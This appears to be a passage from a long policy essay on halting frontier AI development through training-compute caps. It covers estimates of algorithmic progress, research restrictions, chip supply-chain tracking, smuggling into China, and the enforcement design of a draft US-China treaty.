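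| PauseAI | | 10²⁵, unless safety is certain |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ (reporting) | 10²⁷ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training) |

Aguirre's cap comes closest to the popular idea of a halt, because in March 2025 no model had been trained with that much compute. Companies would soon have reached it, though, since training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that had just reached 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 10²⁷ in about 17 months. Aguirre admits that a cap is a blunt tool and probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is quite low. For such systems he relies on strict legal liability.

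Choosing between a cap of 10²⁴ and one of 10²⁷ mostly means choosing which mistake to risk. A cap that is too high might allow the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, while one that is too low forbids a lot of harmless work and gives more companies and countries a reason to resist. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept a ban on many harmless training runs, but a government that sees the danger as remote is much harder to persuade.

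All these numbers depend on how one counts operations. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but most developers now train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers gain nothing by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress, and usually measure it by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach a given level of ability. The term is a little misleading because it also covers better training data. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A cap that would stay useful for a decade at the low end of that range might be obsolete within a couple of years at the high end.

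The lower figure is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Several other estimates are close to it. *The Price of Progress* gets about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4. Ho's study left out post-training, which has since become a large part of how developers improve their models.

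The figure of 60 is from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on a general index of ability, Scher found the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how quickly the minimum compute fell. The weighted average of these lines was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, though the highest figure should not be taken literally. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and was better.

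Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. Shah thought the result was too high for several reasons. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and reasoning models do well partly because they compute for longer when they answer, which the training figure leaves out. But Shah agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress, and the two made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score in September 2025. Scher expected someone to match that score within a year using about a twentieth as much compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lay between 2 and 200, so the upper figure Barnett takes from Scher is higher than Scher's best guess.

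*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a more formal method. It assumes that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its methods, b:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much ability increases with more compute. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the best methods, it fell by a factor of about 9. But k is hard to estimate. Scher points out that the main analysis used only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the result could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

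Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50, though he warned that his estimate could easily change. The main problem is a lack of data, because companies seldom reveal their training compute and models soon reach the maximum score on most tests. About tenfold a year seems a reasonable central guess, and at that rate a compute cap would have to fall much faster than at the threefold rate in MIRI's treaty draft.

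The prospects for a halt look somewhat less bleak given Scher's distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier. The estimate of 60 is for catching up, where developers can copy a leader's methods and distill its models. It applies to how soon developers working within a cap might match the best models that existed when the halt began. Progress towards the more dangerous models that a halt is meant to prevent should be slower, though nobody can measure by how much.

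Efficiency gains also seem to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new methods by using them to train small models. Earlier work had suggested a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run, the gain might be only 20-fold over the same period, or 1.35 times a year. Most of the gain at large scale came from two changes. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text.

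If this is right, a cap would slow the progress that would make it necessary to lower the cap, because people confined to small training runs would benefit less from new methods. The evidence is thin. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also suspects that most recent progress has come from better data, which the experiments did not test.

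### When the cap would reach ordinary computers

Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁴ FLOP to train when a halt began. If methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, the same model would take 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years and 10²² after 4.2. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could then train it in a week. If methods improved by a factor of 60 a year, training would take only 10²² FLOP after 1.1 years.

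The general formula for the number of years is ln(a/b) / ln(r), where a is the compute needed now, b is the amount it must fall to, and r is the yearly improvement. Dangerous models might well take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP with current methods, since the companies have passed that level many times without a catastrophe. If they would take 10²⁷, a cap of 10²⁴ gives regulators a buffer:

| Yearly improvement | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ | From 10²⁷ to 10²² |
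|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

The middle column shows how long the cap could stay at 10²⁴ FLOP before a dangerous model fit under it, and the last column shows how long until small, unmonitored clusters were enough to train one. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would leave no buffer in this example.

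Gaming computers would come next. The best gaming cards are about a fifth as fast as an H100. A card running all year at 40% of its peak speed would do about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. In the example where a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP now, a hobbyist willing to run one card for a year could train such a model after about 12 years of threefold yearly improvement, or 5.6 years of tenfold yearly improvement. These times are probably too short, because they ignore the card's small memory and the likelihood that small runs benefit less from new methods. Still, they show what worries halt advocates. Barnett thinks that limiting compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card were enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

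Faster hardware would add to the problem even if methods did not improve. Aguirre cites evidence that the cost of a given performance has fallen by about 30% a year, and expects a fixed limit on computing speed to apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. He concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for long if the most capable models improved as quickly as image recognition once did, by 2.5 times a year. Most current estimates of that rate are higher.

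Someone also has to lower the cap in time. Miotti's treaty would have governments meet at least once a year to review the cap, but the compute needed for a given capability might fall tenfold in a year. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute regulation, suggested reviewing thresholds every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could keep the cap too high by doing nothing. The pressure to do so would grow as a lower cap affected more universities and small companies.

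### Restricting research

Lowering the cap cannot offset better methods forever, so the MIRI draft is also meant to stop the methods from improving. Article VIII covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would sort such research into a controlled kind, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited kind, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

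Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a cap alone will not pause AI development, even if it is set below the amount of compute developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models trained under it. So a compute cap without research limits slows AI development but doesn't really halt it.

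Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances, which give less warning than gradual progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery during a halt would cut a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.4 × 10²³ before anyone could respond. Such discoveries are not very rare. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

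Article IX's plan for verifying that this research had stopped relies mainly on there being few people who can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they worked. The two countries could also place auditors in organisations that might do such research, such as former AI companies. Each government would set up an agency to punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Inspectors would look for new methods in any training run above 10²² FLOP, since an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research.

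Parts of this have precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The draft also mentions American export controls on cryptography, a less encouraging example because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

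These measures would probably work best against large companies. *Why a research ban?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. That figure is a guess, but such a law would plausibly deter most of them, because few people want to break a law that intelligence agencies take seriously and no company could openly spend billions on doing so. Scher and colleagues are less confident about small groups. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed, especially if they were working on a new kind of AI that needed little compute.

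The restrictions would be a serious loss of scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they would normally be a bad idea. In the United States they might also be unconstitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the nuclear secrecy law violated free speech. AI research would be far harder to restrict than nuclear weapons research, because the methods are already public, tens of thousands of people attend the main conferences, and many of the same ideas have harmless uses. A better way to train a medical model would often be a better way to train a general one too, and officials would have to decide when it was.

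Some of the most valuable discoveries are very easy to pass on. DeepMind's 2022 finding, that models should be smaller and train on more text, can be stated in one sentence. If most progress now comes from better data, as Ho believes, the forbidden research would include a lot of work that looks like ordinary editing and filtering. But the leading companies spend billions on data, and a ban would stop that. The realistic aim would be to slow progress from 10 times a year to perhaps 1.5 times. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP would still need more than 10²² eleven years later.

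A cap on compute may itself help to achieve this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a survey by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest past advances had required a lot of compute to develop and test. Researchers could not just try them on small models and scale up the result. If that remains true, people doing forbidden research in secret would struggle to tell which of their ideas worked. AI systems that could do the research themselves would be a bigger problem, since interviews and employment records only help against human researchers. Barnett expects restraint to become far more difficult once such systems exist.

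### Lifting the cap

Some critics accept that a cap could hold but worry about what would happen when it ended. Chips and ideas would accumulate while it was in force, and developers could then use them all at once. AI would improve in a sudden jump, which might be more dangerous than the steady progress the cap interrupted. People call this stored-up potential an overhang.

The jump could be very large. Suppose governments capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP for five years without restricting research, and methods improved threefold each year. Developers who then returned to runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 100 times the compute the cap had allowed, with methods 243 times better than when the cap began. Most of the improvement in methods would already have shown up in models trained under the cap, so people would have had some chance to get used to it, but the hundredfold increase in compute would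 come all at once. Finke adds that if developers expected a cap to expire on a fixed date, they could spend the final months preparing for its end, and governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover those preparations.

Halt advocates have answered an older version of the overhang argument. It held that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that the best models always need most of the world's chips and no large reserve is left for a sudden jump. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* replies that intelligence probably has thresholds, so a gradual increase in computing could still produce an abrupt change. It also argues that nobody learns to make AI safe merely by building more of it sooner. According to the page, Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more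 hardware, which would make any overhang bigger.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to race, but it does not show how to end a halt safely. Research restrictions would help because fewer new methods would build up during the halt. But the MIRI draft would let factories keep making AI chips under supervision, so the stock of hardware would keep growing. That would matter most if a country suddenly left the treaty and used its chips for one enormous training run.

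Finke's answer is to raise the cap in steps. In his example scenario, governments would agree to a fixed period of restriction and set up an organisation at the start to spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing the cap. A state could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in ten equal steps, for example, would multiply it by about 1.6 each time, and inspectors could test the resulting models before allowing the next step. An orderly end like this seems manageable. If the halt collapsed because one side cheated or an election changed a government's policy, nobody would be raising the cap in steps, and the overhang would be a real danger.

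### Other yardsticks

The cap has to fall because it limits the compute used to train a model, not what the model can do. A limit on measured capability wouldn't have to fall, since a given score would mean the same thing however efficiently a developer had reached it. PauseAI, for instance, combines its compute limit with a rule about abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. But developers can measure abilities only after at least some of the training, when the dangerous model may already exist.

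The tests are also weak evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot certify a model as safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the result considerably, and no one can anticipate every harmful ability. A model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it may or may not be dangerous in practice. Answering biology questions, for example, is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon. Other possible measures are no better. The number of weights in a model tends to rise with its training compute but is harder to monitor, and there is no standard measure of data quality.

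A government that only wanted to slow development could limit the share of its computing power that each company uses for training and research. The strictest version, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues list as an option, would reserve all of it for inference. A milder rule might allow 10% for training and research and leave the rest for customers. Regulators would not need to know how efficient a company's methods were, and the rule would limit experiments as well as the final training run. But the amount allowed would grow with the company's total. A company that tripled its computing power every year would have more for training and research after three years than it had in total at the start.

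A rule could also restrict which models companies may use for their own AI research, for instance by allowing only those at least a year old. This would delay the use of each new model in building the next one. It would suit pacing better than a halt, because during a halt every existing model would eventually become old enough to use. A one-year rule adopted today would let companies use Claude Fable 5.2 for research from late 2027, so a lasting halt would need a list of permitted models instead. To enforce either rule, inspectors would need access to records of what a company's staff asked its models to do.

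OpenAI has suggested a measure that lies somewhere between compute and capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Following an idea of Jakub Pachocki's, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text.

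Testers calculate perplexity by giving a model text it has not seen and recording the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. If p is that probability, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p). A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely tokens, and a lower number is better. A limit based on perplexity would not need repeated adjustment for algorithmic progress, because better pre-training methods lower perplexity just as extra compute does. Perplexity also falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, so developers can often forecast it before a run, which they cannot do with most abilities.

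Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the idea, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is strong because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Z.ai attributed every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training, so a limit on perplexity might have missed the improvement completely. But reinforcement learning takes computation, so governments could cover much of this gap by keeping a compute cap alongside the perplexity limit.

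## Tracking the chips that training needs

Governments can enforce a compute cap only if they know where the chips are. Halt advocates think this is feasible because several steps in making an AI chip each depend on one to three companies. They are roughly right about the number of companies, but those companies have already sold many millions of chips, which governments would also have to find.

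### The companies that make AI chips

Nvidia designs AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest. Google is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. Nearly all AI chip designers use the same manufacturer, so the number of designers matters less for tracking.

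That manufacturer is TSMC of Taiwan. It had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%, then China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These figures include cheap chips for televisions and laptops. For the most advanced processors, Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share at around 90%, and they think only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

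TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies).

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that they can supply data very quickly. Three companies make almost all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix earned 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (rounded figures). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter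 and SK hynix $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026).

In the next step, called packaging, a company mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a single base. TSMC does much of this work itself. Firms such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo then build the finished chips into servers. There are many more server makers than chipmakers, so inspectors would want to count the chips before they reach the server makers.

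### New chips and old ones

Article VI of the MIRI draft would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would start where companies make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The same plants make phone processors, but inspectors could tell the two apart because AI chips have a lot of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

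Members of the treaty could normally sell each other AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the sale, but selling chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China. A chip is typically used for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. To prevent stockpiling, the treaty's council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

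Barnett thinks tracking new production would be much easier than tracking chips already sold. A few factories make nearly all new chips, and inspectors could count the chips as they leave. Buyers may resell their chips, and there may be no formal record of where smuggled chips went. Governments that expect a halt might stockpile chips. They may also have chips in military data centres that they would not want foreigners to see, and even a government with no hidden chips would struggle to prove it without letting inspectors in.

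Production could become harder to monitor if someone invented a way to make AI chips without enormous factories. Barnett considers this unlikely in the near term, since new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

### Registering every cluster above 16 chips

Article V covers the chips already sold. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, and to bring it into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. By the same deadline, the government would have to submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and then update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

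Large data centres could stay where they were but would be inspected. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move to bigger sites, and their owners could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips mainly because people with unmonitored chips could then do small, legal training runs easily but would find an illegal one impractically slow. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, and two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips. They thought a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce, though they would let the technical body reduce it to eight if necessary.

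A standard server with eight of Nvidia's faster B200 chips already exceeds the threshold. The threshold also affects people who only want to run existing models. A small company could keep Kimi K3 during a halt, but sixteen H100s don't have enough memory to hold it. To run the model on its own AI chips, the company would therefore have to register them or move them to a monitored site, unless it compressed the model or kept part of it in slower, ordinary memory.

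Tracking would affect more people as chips got cheaper. If the price of computing power kept falling by 30% a year, hardware that costs $500,000 now would cost about $14,000 in ten years, which many hobbyists could afford. The draft's ban on designing better AI chips would slow the fall in prices, but governments would still have to choose between monitoring more people and tolerating more unmonitored computing power.

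### How visible a cluster is

Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, but are much less sure about small clusters. In an appendix, they suggest starting with the largest and working down:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
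| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The last deadline contradicts Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold. Two years seems more realistic for finding the smallest clusters, but 16 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in that time.

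Large sites are easy to see because they use so much electricity. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. It needs transmission lines, substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A government could put a data centre inside a mountain and generate the power there, but the generators would still need fuel. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty. Burying the transmission lines instead would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging.

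A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws only about 700 kilowatts before cooling, which would not stand out at an ordinary factory. The authorities would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and police operations against black-market dealers to find one. All of these work much better with the local government's help. If that government is hiding the chips, foreign inspectors depend on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers.

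The clusters that are hard to find are large enough to break the treaty's cap. A thousand hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. But they would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, which the largest training runs have already passed, and 32 years to reach 10²⁷. To secretly train a model beyond the current frontier with current methods, a government would need at least 10,000 chips, and probably far more. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of that size. So chip tracking would miss many smaller violations, but it could probably stop a secret attempt to pass today's frontier, at least while such runs still need that much compute.

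### The world's chips in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, put the world's total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later estimate by the same group implies just over 20 million by the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the total has probably come close to doubling since then.

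Five American companies own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Inspectors could therefore account for most of the world's supply from the records of five companies, which would find it very hard to hide their data centres.

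But accounting for most of the supply is not enough. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. They are responding to the argument that governments needn't bother with existing chips because new ones will soon far outnumber them. A secret project needs a certain number of chips to train a model of a given size, however many other people have. Suppose 6,600 H100-equivalents stayed hidden, or about 0.03% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. They could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. If the world's stock then doubled, the hidden share would halve, but the run would still take about six months.

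Hidden chips eventually break down, and owners could not easily replace them once inspectors were watching the factories. The threat would therefore shrink over time if training methods did not improve. But if methods improved tenfold a year, the chips would become more dangerous much faster than they wore out.

### Smuggling and export controls

The best evidence on how well governments can track chips comes from American efforts to keep them out of China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly 3% of the world's chips and a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations alone provide evidence for nearly 300,000.

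Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since the two countries might record the same shipment differently, but it is very large.

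This is a bad record, but it isn't a fair test of a treaty, because the smuggled chips went to a country whose government had little reason to stop them. Under the MIRI draft, China would be obliged to find them and hand them over for monitoring. The harder problem is that the United States would not know how many to expect. If China declared 600,000 smuggled chips, that might be all of them, or there might be another million, and even a small fraction of that million would be enough for a secret frontier project.

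American policy is also no longer a simple ban. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced new rules in January as part of a plan to sell only certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and certify that customers can protect the chips from theft. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.

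Someone who wants to keep a halt possible could reasonably be torn about such sales. Legal sales leave records that a treaty's inspectors could start from, while a strict ban makes smuggling more profitable, and smuggled chips are the hardest to find. But every legal sale gives China more computing power to use if a treaty fails or never comes about. Selling the chips on condition that the buyer allows inspections would be better for a future halt than either a ban or an ordinary sale.

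### China's own chips

China makes some of its own AI chips, and Huawei is its main designer. David Feith writes on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could grow to seventeen times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip is weaker than Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

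The absolute number matters here too. The estimate puts Huawei's output for the year at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so this is roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. If China put even the lower number in one place and got them to work together efficiently, it could do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under three months. Huawei's output is therefore more than enough to break a halt, even though it is far too small to win an AI race against American companies.

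China's main obstacle to making more AI chips is machinery. ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC makes its best chips with older machines that need more steps and waste more of the output. A shortage of HBM probably limits production as well. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but 蘇 attributes this mostly to chips for laptops, memory and the parts around AI processors, so it is weak evidence of progress on the processors. Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, although it had not yet produced working chips. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that copying the whole supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. Given the prototype, China may need less time than that, but it seems likely to need more than a few years.

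The West can't impose a halt on China just by withholding equipment. China has enough chips, and can make enough more, that a halt would require its agreement.

### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that would run MIRI's treaty. The council would act only when all its members agreed, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body. Scher and colleagues think this arrangement reflects who has the power to make a halt work. If the two countries agreed but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

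Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, would need a special arrangement because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest that it could accept chip inspections on a similar basis.

The council's structure creates a serious weakness. A government could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council must agree unanimously to order an inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, does not let a single country block an inspection. A veto would look very suspicious, and both countries would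 still spy on each other, but neither could count on an inspection to settle its doubts.

Persuading China to join may be harder than writing the rules. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development unless it agrees to mutual limits. MIRI's cap would at least restrict both countries to training runs of the same size. But American companies would keep many times as many chips as China for running existing models, and could use them for training if the treaty collapsed, so China might reasonably ask for limits on the total number of chips as well.

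Countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need permission to buy other advanced chips. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the members forbade that too. Nearly all governments depend on imported chips, so these restrictions would give most of them a good reason to join. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few countries that refused, but that tracking might become infeasible if they already had enough hardware.

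If a country broke the rules, the council could demand extra monitoring, confiscate chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres to prevent superintelligence, and asks the other members not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2010 and 2025 as precedents. These precedents are fairly convincing for a country like Iran, but nobody would lightly bomb a data centre in China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons. If one of them cheated openly, the other's most credible response would be to leave the treaty and start training again, so a halt would last only as long as both preferred it to a race.

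### Liberty and ownership

Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, data centres and their customers would have to register and accept inspections, and anyone reselling the chips would need permission. The chips would eventually have a mechanism that let either country stop them. Many people object to chip tracking because it sounds like a surveillance state, and Alexander's essay replies to this criticism of the plan.

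Alexander compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register, keep records and guard their stock. These rules annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and few people would call the system dictatorial. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. Alexander expects the rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent and make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated industries, with little effect on anybody else. He also points out that banks already report suspicious customers, and OpenAI's staff already review alarming conversations and debate whether to call the police.

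Tracking the chips used for training would not require officials to search people's laptops. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and almost nobody has one at home. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, and no one could organise that in secret. Plan A would consider taxing or redesigning consumer devices only if production roughly doubled, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current rates.

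The comparison with medicines works less well for the search for chips already sold. The MIRI draft suggests informers, police stings and the infiltration of smuggling networks, which is closer to how governments pursue illegal drugs. Alexander himself cites the raids and street searches that followed the ban on cocaine as an example of how enforcement can do more harm than the rule. The police would have few people to pursue if the threshold were 16 H100s, but millions if it had to fall to a single gaming card. The draft would also restrict research, which intrudes on liberty much more than inspecting factories does. Alexander's defence of chip rules does not cover restrictions on research.

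Others object to limits on what people may own. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, accepts that it is advocating such a limit and suggests perhaps eight unmonitored H100s per person. It argues that setting the limit too low would hamper a few interesting projects, while setting it too high could kill everyone. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few private citizens. It would affect small companies and university laboratories more.

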